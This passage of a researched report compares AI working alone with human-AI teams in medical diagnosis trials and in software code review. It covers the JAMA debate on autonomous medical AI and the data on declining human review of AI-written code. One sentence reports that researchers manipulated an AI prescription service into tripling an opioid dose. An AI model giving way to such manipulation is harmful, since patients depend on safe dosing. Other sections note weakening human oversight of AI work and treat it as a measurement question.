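| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| Li and colleagues, mid-career doctors | 42.2% | 68.8% | 90% | 56% |
| Li and colleagues, senior doctors | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% | 79% |

No team scored higher than the AI alone. The lowest share comes from the trial that gave doctors an ordinary chatbot without instruction. Using a purpose-built system on the same cases produced two much higher shares. This fits the idea that better design brings doctors closer to the AI's level, but the trials also differed in other ways. In some, for example, doctors without AI had no reference works, which makes the gain from AI look larger.

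The 52 studies in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which were not limited to chatbots, fit the same pattern. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in Kenya in which AI help did not significantly reduce treatment failures among 9,691 patients. The trial had no AI-alone group, so it cannot be used to compare doctors with AI against AI alone.

The trial by Cusacovich and colleagues comes closest to an exception. The odds of a correct answer were 1.24 times as high for doctors with the assistant as for the assistant alone. But the interval runs from 0.45 to 3.44, so the doctors with the assistant could be much worse or much better, and the researchers do not claim complementarity. The assistant's score alone also depended on the doctor, because it heard only the doctor's questions and the patient's replies, and good questions improved its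 score too. A system that questioned patients itself might do better or worse.

Trials with written cases don't measure what doctors may contribute by collecting the facts, because a person has already collected them. A doctor who finds out things the AI would not have asked about adds value even if the AI then makes the better diagnosis. The best test would have both doctors and AI systems question patients, then compare the diagnoses that the same AI makes from each set of answers.

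The AI could instead make the diagnosis, with the doctor as its adviser. Language models have diagnosed complex written cases more accurately after receiving doctors' lists of possible diagnoses. This would be complementarity if the combination was also more accurate than the doctors alone. But any second list might help a model by adding diagnoses it had left out. To show that the doctor was needed, researchers would have to compare the doctor's list with one from another model.

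## Whether the diagnosis trials carry over to medical care

In August 2026, four writers argued in the medical journal JAMA that what happened in the trials will soon happen in much of real medicine. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they conclude that AI working alone will probably provide better care than physicians who use AI, at least in the parts of medicine that consist of thinking. The writers are Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer doctor and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; Vinod Khosla, a technology investor; and Khosla's son Neal, who runs Curai Health, an online clinic.

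According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Vinod Khosla told Emanuel at conferences in the 2010s that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, and Emanuel replied that the work was too complex. He reconsidered after his friend Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, sent him a copy of his own book, *A Giant Leap*. Wachter expects doctors using AI to provide the best care and AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class", whereas Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI-only care to be better.

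### The argument in JAMA

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Generative AI already matches or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. A doctor who corrects such an AI will probably make its work worse.
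3. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it lose skill.
4. AI that works without a doctor will therefore probably be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030, and may give the best care there.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) list the main results behind the claim that AI is already ahead:

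| Task | AI | Doctors | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about the patient's complaint (Google's AMIE) | 97% rated favourably | 50% | 159 simulated consultations |
| Prescribing appropriate treatment (AMIE) | 90% | 37% | 159 simulated consultations |
| Ranking the right diagnosis first (OpenAI's o3) | 60% | 15.9% | 377 complex cases for o3, 302 of them for doctors |
| Diagnosis on a budget for tests (Microsoft's system) | Right about four times as often, at $2,396 a case | $2,963 a case | 56 difficult cases |
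| Reaching the best insulin dose (a voice assistant) | Median of 15 days | More than 56 days | Patients with type 2 diabetes |
| Recommending optimal treatment in urgent care | 77.1% | 67.1% | 461 real visits |

The doctors whom Microsoft's system beat had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, all of which doctors can normally use at work. Only the studies in the last two rows involved real patients. The insulin result may be due as much to the assistant's availability as to its judgement, since an assistant at home can adjust a dose far more often than a clinic can.

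Emanuel and his co-authors claim that doctors make a stronger AI perform worse, citing the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, the analysis of 52 clinical studies and the first GPT-4 trial, all described in earlier sections. They attribute this mainly to algorithm aversion, which they say appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. They also cite chess, repeating the doubtful claim that engines overtook human-engine teams in 2017.

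They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that a few studies since 2024 found doctors level with AI or ahead of it, for example on cases with unusual features and on an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. They also acknowledge that language models still behave unpredictably when testers try to trip them up, and that no current robot can deliver a baby or perform a colonoscopy alone. They make an exception for radiology, where they think doctors and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. This fits their second premise, which concerns only tasks where the AI is ahead. But the radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied gained nothing on average from an AI's predictions, so combining the two does not automatically help in radiology.

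Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla's company treats patients with AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* quotes the writer Kent Anderson, who called the essay "basically an ad in editorial clothing". The cancer doctor Vinay Prasad replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. He may be right, but the same problem in other JAMA essays does not defend this one.

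The authors' financial interest is a reason to look at how they chose their evidence, though it does not refute their argument. According to epocrates, they dismissed an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, since newer models do better, but their second premise rests on the 2024 meta-analysis, whose systems were mostly older still. The premise still has support despite this inconsistency only because the 2026 analysis of generative AI found a similar shortfall.

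### Cases that arrive ready-made

The most common objection is that the evidence comes from outside real medical practice. For this reason, the cardiologist Eric Topol says the claim that AI outperforms doctors "remains unproven" (quoted in Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Emanuel agrees that there have been too few tests in real clinics and blames unsettled rules on regulation, liability and payment, but this explanation doesn't replace the missing evidence.

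Written cases leave out the work of collecting the facts. Patients forget things, contradict themselves and mention the important symptom as they are leaving. Doctors call a short, accurate summary of a patient's condition a "problem representation", and many regard producing one from such material as the core of their skill. A reader who commented on Prasad's post argues that in every case where a model beat doctors, an expert had already assembled the facts and checked that they were complete and true. If so, the doctors had no false facts to correct, and the trials could not measure one of the most useful things a doctor does.

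AMIE is a partial answer because it gathered information by conversation, though from simulated patients. MIRA is another. It worked on 311 cases using simulated health records and diagnosed 87.8% of them correctly, compared with 78.1% for doctors, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. Wachter, the best-known critic of the JAMA essay, concedes in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that AI will ultimately learn to build an accurate summary from a messy, real-world case. Whether it can do so yet is still in dispute.

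A study from February 2026 suggests that chatbots often do badly when patients describe their own problems. Members of the public consulted chatbots about medical problems, and the models did far better alone than with these users. TecnoAndroid reports that most people failed to communicate effectively with the models and so didn't benefit from the models' medical knowledge. Although adding a person made the AI worse, this gives Emanuel and his co-authors little support, because an AI doctor always has to work with a patient. The models scored well alone because they were reading finished cases, which nobody can offer as care. The right baseline for autonomous medicine is therefore the AI with a patient.

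Emanuel answers that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast covers the next four years. Models may well learn to ask better questions. Until they do, it may still take a doctor to get the facts from a patient.

The urgent-care comparison in the table is closer to practice because the AI collected its own information from real patients instead of working from a case prepared by an expert. Shahriar's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes how K Health's tool questioned patients in an app for about five minutes, read their records and recommended a diagnosis and treatment before a video visit with a doctor. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal or reasonable in 86% of visits and the doctors' decisions in 79%. The doctors may have had the AI's recommendations before they decided, so their results may be closer to those of a doctor-AI team than of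 doctors working alone.

The visits were easy, however. The researchers began with 733 visits for common complaints such as coughs and urinary symptoms. They dropped 94 with incomplete records and another 133, a fifth of the remainder, because the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and eight of the study's authors worked for K Health. In more than half of the 199 visits where the AI and the doctor differed, the first two reviewers disagreed so sharply that a third reviewer was needed.

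AI beats doctors on written cases, and probably on simple complaints that a short questionnaire can capture. For patients who have several illnesses and give a confused account of their symptoms, AI's advantage is still a prediction.

### Whether doctors make the AI worse in a clinic

Emanuel told Southwick that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. He is right about the arithmetic, but none of the medical systems in these studies is nearly that accurate. An AI that ranks the right diagnosis first in 60% of hard cases leaves a doctor plenty to correct. Doctors in the trials did worse than the AI mainly because they rejected good suggestions, which can happen however accurate the AI is.

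Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its patient records. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes as the clinician types them and shows a red alert for anything it classifies as seriously wrong. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and work much as nurse practitioners do. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the AI's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them and unsafe to some degree in 42.

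Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their decision was justified in only 284. Since nearly all the advice was good, most of the unjustified decisions were probably failures to act on it. The panel was reviewing records, so clinicians who saw the patient may sometimes have had reasons the panel didn't know about. Even so, the figures make it hard to believe that clinicians reliably know when to overrule an AI.

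They don't show that the AI would have done better alone, because every alert depended on what a clinician had found and written down. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound from an infant's heart through her stethoscope. She says she would have sent the child home on any other day, and credits the tool with helping her. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool may have supplied the judgement Njeri lacked, but someone still had to listen to the child's chest.

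Doctors may also override AI less often in practice than in a trial, where rejecting its advice has no consequences for them. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, imagines a specialist who judges a cyst in a patient's thyroid harmless, while an AI flags it as probable cancer. To reject the flag, the specialist has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify skipping a biopsy, and the patient suffers if the AI turns out to be right. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter cites the legal scholar Michelle Mello on the risk of accepting wrong advice. A doctor who has watched an AI get 20 cases right will tend to trust the next one, and the patient will sue the doctor if it is wrong. The burden of rejecting advice and the trust built by past successes both push doctors towards agreeing with the AI. That would bring a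 team's accuracy closer to the AI's own and leave the doctor with less to add.

The second premise is the best supported of the three, but only for doctors who review an AI's answers one by one, which is a narrower arrangement than Emanuel and his co-authors suggest. A clinic could instead divide the cases. K Health's tool declined to advise on a fifth of otherwise suitable cases, and those could go to a doctor while the AI handled the rest. The study did not test how well doctors handled the declined cases, so it is unknown whether this would work better than using the AI for every case. Nothing in the evidence that Emanuel and his co-authors cite rules it out.

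### Better notes and the same outcomes

Sumant Ranji, a doctor who writes about the quality of health care, doubts that these studies measure the right thing. Researchers have long judged care by its structures, its processes (such as taking a history or following a guideline) and its outcomes (such as whether the patient recovers). In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, he points out that hospitals spent decades improving processes that turned out to do little for patients.

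Ranji cites the Kenyan trial as a case where the process of care improved but the outcome did not. An earlier study by OpenAI and Penda Health, covering nearly 40,000 visits, had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. The randomised trial then found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans among clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, against 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not have it.

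The trial did not clearly show a benefit. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the tool could have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one more, in a setting where treatment fails for about 20 per 1,000. Preventing 13 would be a large reduction, but the researchers think any benefit is modest. They note that a trial able to detect modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients.

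Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so better decisions change average outcomes only slightly. Ranji's objection applies to doctors too, because if better process is weak evidence that AI improves care, it is also weak evidence that a doctor's review does. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody has a good figure for how often doctors misdiagnose patients, and wants studies to measure it. Ranji's objection is a reason to doubt the size of AI's lead, but it doesn't support keeping a doctor in the loop.

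### Whether the gap will widen

The forecast for 2030 depends on AI continuing to pull ahead. It has done so quickly on written cases, and most of the studies in the essay predate reasoning models like o1, according to epocrates. Harlan Krumholz, a cardiologist quoted in Kolata's *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, says that AI's diagnostic reasoning already outpaces doctors'. He too has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of two AI start-ups.

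Better reasoning does not supply missing facts, so AI's lead over doctors should grow fastest where the facts are already in the medical record. It should grow more slowly where someone has to collect them by talking to and examining the patient, at least until AI systems can do that too.

The other half of the premise is that doctors will get worse. The authors cite a study of specialists who perform colonoscopies with AI, which a later section examines. If deskilling is widespread, it lowers the scores of doctors working alone and makes them worse at reviewing AI's work. It also complicates the authors' plans, because Emanuel says hospitals will need doctors who can manage without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks, and routine reliance on AI would make such doctors scarce.

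### What doctors do besides deciding

Wachter's main reply, in the essay *On Straw Men and Doormen*, is about doctors' duties beyond diagnosis. Luxury buildings still employ doormen, who accept parcels, feed residents' pets and listen to complaints, although people once expected automatic doors to replace them. Wachter thinks doctors have similar but more important duties, such as telling a patient that an illness is fatal or guiding someone to the choice that suits them. He agrees with Emanuel that people sometimes worsen an AI's results.

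The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, takes a firmer line and calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should assist doctors. In August 2026 it published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society under which doctors remain responsible for weighing evidence and risks against each patient's goals. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that doctors "have to be in the loop". He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, and denied that performing a diagnostic test is practising medicine. The American College of Physicians also holds that AI should not replace doctors' decisions.

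Prasad answers that human contact doesn't have to come from a specialist. He guesses that an oncologist spends about 5% of the week in long end-of-life conversations, and that a nurse with a good bedside manner could often have them instead. Having an AI choose the treatment and a nurse visit the patient at home might serve the patient better than a trip to a specialist's office. Emanuel accepts that empathy is becoming a larger part of medicine and wants medical schools to change their training accordingly.

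In September 2026, Wachter published a response from Emanuel and Baker-Butler on his own site and wrote that he agreed with them on more than the headlines might suggest. He still finds their view too optimistic about technology, and thinks patients will go on valuing what doctors offer beyond diagnosis and the choice of treatment. The doorman comparison supports that view well, but it doesn't show that doctors make those decisions better than AI, so the AMA needs a separate argument for giving the doctor the last word. It has one in accountability, but Whyte's chest-pain question appeals to what patients would want, which could change.

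Doormen also survive mainly where residents can pay for them. The same may happen to doctors, and patients without one could then get worse care or just less company. Wachter assumes worse care when he uses the phrase "economy class". Rajiva Gupta, a doctor writing in the Hindustan Times, warns India against AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor, partly because systems that work elsewhere may not suit Indian patients.

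### AI that already acts without a doctor

A few systems already make medical decisions by themselves, within limits. IDx-DR examines diabetic patients for eye damage in a primary care office, and was the first AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared to make such a diagnosis without a specialist's review, according to the AMA's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*. In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. A clinician sets the targets and limits, and the system may withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions, according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*.

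The US government has asked companies to develop AI that would manage heart failure independently, writes an emergency doctor who has joined an AI company in the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026). Only 1% of heart failure patients receive the recommended combination of drugs, and more than half die within five years. The doctor argues that many Americans are choosing between AI and no care at all. For them it doesn't matter whether a doctor with AI would do better than the AI alone, because no doctor is available. An adequate AI could help them a great deal, but it could also hurt them. Researchers recently manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose.

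Given these programmes, the forecast that AI will work without doctors in some workflows by 2030 looks safe, even cautious. The larger claim, that AI alone will provide the best care available in those workflows, remains untested. Regulators clear a system if it is safe and accurate enough for its purpose. They don't require it to outperform a doctor who uses the same system. Testing the larger claim would take a trial in which real patients saw a doctor, a doctor with AI, or an AI that had to ask its own questions, and researchers followed them long enough to see who got better. Insulin dosing would be a good place to start, because the AI can act on measurements and a blood test shows whether the dose was right.

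## Software development, where people review what AI writes

The doctors in the trials worked through each case with an AI adviser. Many programmers now do the reverse, checking work that an AI has done. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, consider software by far the most advanced use of generative AI to date, so it is the best place to see what people add once they move from making things to checking them.

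A programmer saves changes to a program's code in small steps called commits. When the work is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, which proposes adding it to the project's main version. A colleague reads the code and either asks for corrections or approves it. Once the code is approved, the team merges it into the main version, which they periodically package as a release for users.

The first widely used AI coding tools, from 2022, completed code as a programmer typed. Next, agents wrote and edited code alongside the programmer. The newest agents take a written task and return a whole pull request, so the programmer only writes the instructions and reviews the result. By June 2026 agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

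A programmer who rejects good code usually gets an explanation or a second version, so the mistake wastes time more often than it leads to wrong code. In medicine, a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis ends up with a wrong one. Unnecessary code review may barely affect error counts but still delay everyone's work.

### More code but few more releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub programmers between 2022 and 2026, using Microsoft's records to see when each one took up which AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer in the same week a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to be using AI at the time may have been using it privately. For programmers who had adopted all three kinds of tool, output changed as follows:

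| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work in the later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. But the steepest drop in the table comes before review. Seventeen times as many lines went into about four times as many files, so much of the extra code was probably bulk. Review can explain only the drop after the pull request, from 2.5 times to 1.3 times.

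Their model treats each stage as a combination of the work arriving from the stage before and the human effort spent on it. They estimate how easily one can replace the other at 0.25, on a scale where 0 means not at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification for illustration, the output of a stage is

[½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where X is the arriving work and H the human effort, both 1 at the start. Doubling X alone raises output by 21%. No amount of extra code raises it by more than 26% unless people also put in more effort.

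Demirer and colleagues call this strong complementarity, which in economics means only that output depends on both inputs as firms now organise the work. The estimate cannot show whether a person's review improves on the AI's own work, because a company rule that a person must click "approve" would hold back releases in the same way even if nobody read the code.

New apps appeared faster in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need time to find them.

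Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a similar gap inside companies, using data from Jellyfish, a platform that tracks the work of engineering teams. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the data covered 300 million events, such as commits and pull requests, and more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains that Chen and Stratton worked out when each company began using AI, then compared changes around that date across companies that adopted at different times.

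After companies introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which teams completed features and other planned tasks did not change significantly, and the tasks did not become larger or more complex. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for corrections nearly doubled.

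The companies also raised the share of employees who did reviews by 14%. Pull requests rose by 23% with no clear change in total employment, so each reviewer handled only about 8% more of them. A small rise in load can make a busy queue much longer, but the extra corrections suggest that each pull request also took more work.

Reviewers may be only part of the reason for the missing features. Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier draft, suggested that writing code was never the bottleneck for many teams, since they also have to agree on requirements and designs. It added that cautious companies were giving AI low-risk work such as fixing old bugs, which adds few new features.

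### How one company changed its reviews

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

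Part of that increase would probably have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and estimated a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use reached by April 2026. They consider this an upper bound for the industry because the company had many new projects and no limit on AI spending.

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The company dealt with the difference mostly by moving review to software:

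| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a person's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a person's approval, without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests than before, but because the total had tripled, they still reviewed roughly twice as many. The amount of careful review per person hardly changed. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The records don't distinguish approvals by people who read the code and found nothing wrong from approvals by people who didn't read it.

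People did not get faster at careful review either. The 90th-percentile time to finish a pull request rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and fell again in 2026. For pull requests that received written comments from a person, it was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the rush. The company recovered its speed by sending fewer changes through careful human review.

### Less human review in open projects

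Other records show that people review less where AI does more, though habits that predate AI explain some of the difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public code repositories for AI research, from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

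Among people who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell below 30%. But that share was only about half in early 2024, before agents were in use, so these contributors already had less of their work reviewed than others did.

In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines, most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Reviewers approved AI-assisted pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members, even though the contributors who know a program least are usually the ones whose work most needs checking.

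Companies seem to be skipping reviews and waiting longer for them at the same time. Faros AI, which sells tools for analysing developers' work, compared periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, median time in review was 441.5% longer in the high-use periods, and developers merged 31.3% more pull requests without review.

Some of the decline may come from how researchers count reviews. In some new tools, a developer reviews the code inside a conversation with the agent, and no pull request records it. Some projects have turned pull requests off. In others, people now contribute earlier, by steering the agent while it works, as *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes. A developer who spends an hour correcting an agent's plan and then merges the result without comment would count as not having reviewed it.

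### What the AI laboratories report

The labs that build coding agents also use them heavily, but the figures they publish are self-reported. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude led.

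OpenAI's figures suggest a larger role for people. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed human intervention. The figure excludes failed tasks, and an intervention could be anything from rescuing a failing project to answering a small question. To learn how much the people added, OpenAI would have to run the same tasks without them.

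Inside these companies, too, the work that remains is largely checking. At a talk in June 2026, according to O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, said that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, code review and security do. Epoch AI found that on a small but growing share of days, a contributor to OpenAI's Codex project merged work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Three AI models made those time estimates, so they are rough. Even so, nobody could redo that much work in a day to check it, so reviewers have to rely on tests, samples or other AI systems.

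### Whether people are correcting the code or delaying it

If AI code still needs human correction, review takes longer because there is more to fix. Requests for corrections nearly doubled in Chen and Stratton's data, which supports this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. In 2025, projects also rejected agents' pull requests more often than people's, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025).

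At the company He and colleagues studied, the evidence is weaker. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging and received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author, but they went through no more rounds of revision. Reviewers seem to have given AI code more attention, perhaps because they found it harder to follow or trusted it less.

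Chen and Stratton's figure for comments is also hard to interpret. Comments per pull request rose by 35%, but by March 2026 AI agents were writing 23% of all review comments. If the 35% rise includes the agents' comments, people's comments per pull request rose by only about 4%.

The opposing view is that human review now mainly slows development down. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. Its main evidence is that the best systems went from solving about 2% to over 70% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in open-source projects, in roughly two years. Dario Amodei expects the centaur phase in software to be short, which also depends on AI taking over the checking.

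But SWE-bench tests whether an AI can write code that passes a project's tests. A reviewer also checks what the tests miss, such as whether anyone wants the feature and whether the next programmer will understand the code. The scores are also less impressive than they look. OpenAI stopped recommending the test's curated version in February 2026, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

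AI reviewers can also have too much information in common with the AI that wrote the code. A similar model may misunderstand the task in the same way and approve the mistake, whereas a person may know why a customer asked for the feature.

### What defects and reverts show

At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests that were later undone, or reverted, fell slightly as people reviewed a smaller share of the code. This suggests that human review had not been catching many serious mistakes. Within a week of merging AI-written code, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after merging other code. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they were probably just busier.

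The company's human approvals therefore probably had not been preventing a large number of obvious errors. Reverts miss slower damage, such as bugs that nobody has noticed and code that becomes hard to change, and the company may have labelled safer changes as AI-written. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than any other kind of pull request, to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

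Figures from vendors are also inconclusive. Jellyfish, discussing Chen and Stratton's earlier draft, said that code quality did not seem to be suffering. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes an older Faros AI study of over 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and had 9% more bugs. If Faros counted both in the same way, bugs per pull request fell by about 45%, even though the average pull request was two and a half times as large. But teams that take up AI quickly may differ from others in ways that also affect bugs, and a team that reviews less may notice fewer of them.

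### How to tell the two explanations apart

A company could randomly assign AI-written changes to review by a person, by an AI or by both, then count failures and repairs over the following year. The company in He and colleagues' study already merges many changes without human review, but it chooses which ones, so comparing them with the rest would mostly reflect those choices. If people add something, changes that both reviewed should fail less often than changes that only the AI reviewed. The failure rates should be about the same if human review only adds delay, and changes without it should reach users sooner.

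A faster test would be to plant known bugs in changes that an AI reviewer has already approved and count how many of the remaining errors people catch. Human reviewers' judgement about whether a change was worth making would need a separate measure, such as whether users adopt the feature.

Without such experiments, the best available sign is how often reviewers ask for corrections as models improve. Chen and Stratton expect better AI code to need less manual review, which would ease much of the bottleneck, but their data up to March 2026 do not yet show this, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). Fewer requests for corrections would be a good sign only if reviewers were still reading the code, since reviewers who approve everything without reading it would also request none.

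## Augmentation as a lasting arrangement or a stage before automation

Programmers still have jobs reviewing AI's code, even though code review data cannot show whether they improve the result. Whether people keep such jobs depends not only on accuracy but also on how their pay compares with the cost of running an AI, and on customers, some of whom want a person however good the AI is.

### The argument that augmentation keeps people relevant

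A popular slogan holds that AI won't replace you, but a person using AI will. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Here's Why We Are Living During the Most Beautifully Balanced Era* notes that people usually take this to mean that a person with AI beats a person without it. As a promise of lasting work, the slogan also needs a person with AI to beat the AI alone. The full argument has four premises:

1. A job consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them well.
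2. A person working with AI does better than the AI alone.
3. Employers will therefore keep paying people to work with AI.
4. All of this will stay true as AI improves.

The conclusion is that people who learn to work with AI will stay relevant.

AI can do only some of the tasks in most jobs today, but the number of tasks left over is a poor guide to how safe a job is. In the January edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that they used it for only two of the nine tasks in data entry work. One of those two, reading documents and entering what they contain, takes up most of the working day, and Claude usually does it successfully.

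The evidence that a person with AI does better than the AI alone is much weaker, because the studies people cite often compare people with AI to people without it. Legge (2025), in a Stanford article on complementarity, describes a study of more than 5,000 customer support agents by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Agents who received suggested replies from an AI resolved 14% more issues an hour, and novices and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more. Those are large gains over unaided people, but they don't show how well the AI would have answered customers on its own. When the experiments in earlier sections tested an AI alone and it was stronger than the person, it usually also beat the two working together.

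Anthropic's January data offer weak evidence that people help. Claude succeeded in 67% of conversations in its own app, where people can reply and ask for corrections, but in only 49% of requests that reached it directly from other companies' software. However, the two groups involved different tasks, and Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded.

Even if human-AI teams do better, employers may need fewer people. Ten people who each write ten reports a week can meet a demand for 100 reports. If AI lets each person write 20, five people are enough, unless lower prices lead customers to order more. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), six start-ups built around AI estimated how many people they would employ without it. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), an article in Hungarian, reports that the average was four times their current staff. Everyone at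 those firms works with AI and still has a role, but by these estimates the firms avoided hiring three more people, on average, for each person they employ. Some of the firms might not exist without AI, so these may not all be lost jobs.

The last premise, that all this will stay true as AI improves, is the one that people dispute most.

### Software's centaur phase

Dario Amodei doubts that augmentation will last. In a 2026 conversation on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*, quoted in the Carried Away newsletter essay *Nothing to Check*, he said, "We're already in our centaur phase for software," and added that the period "may be very brief". He accepts that people improve on AI in software today, but disagrees with the augmentation argument about how long they will continue to do so. He also expects demand for engineers to rise for a while, so more jobs for programmers would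 not prove him wrong.

Human-computer chess teams kept their advantage for somewhere between ten and 25 years, which gives little reason to expect a short augmentation phase. *Nothing to Check* argues that the phase lasts longer where people can explain and check the machine's work, as in chess and driving, and ends quickly where experts rely on intuition. In Go, a board game whose best players often cannot justify their moves, a computer beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and no major tournament for human-computer teams followed.

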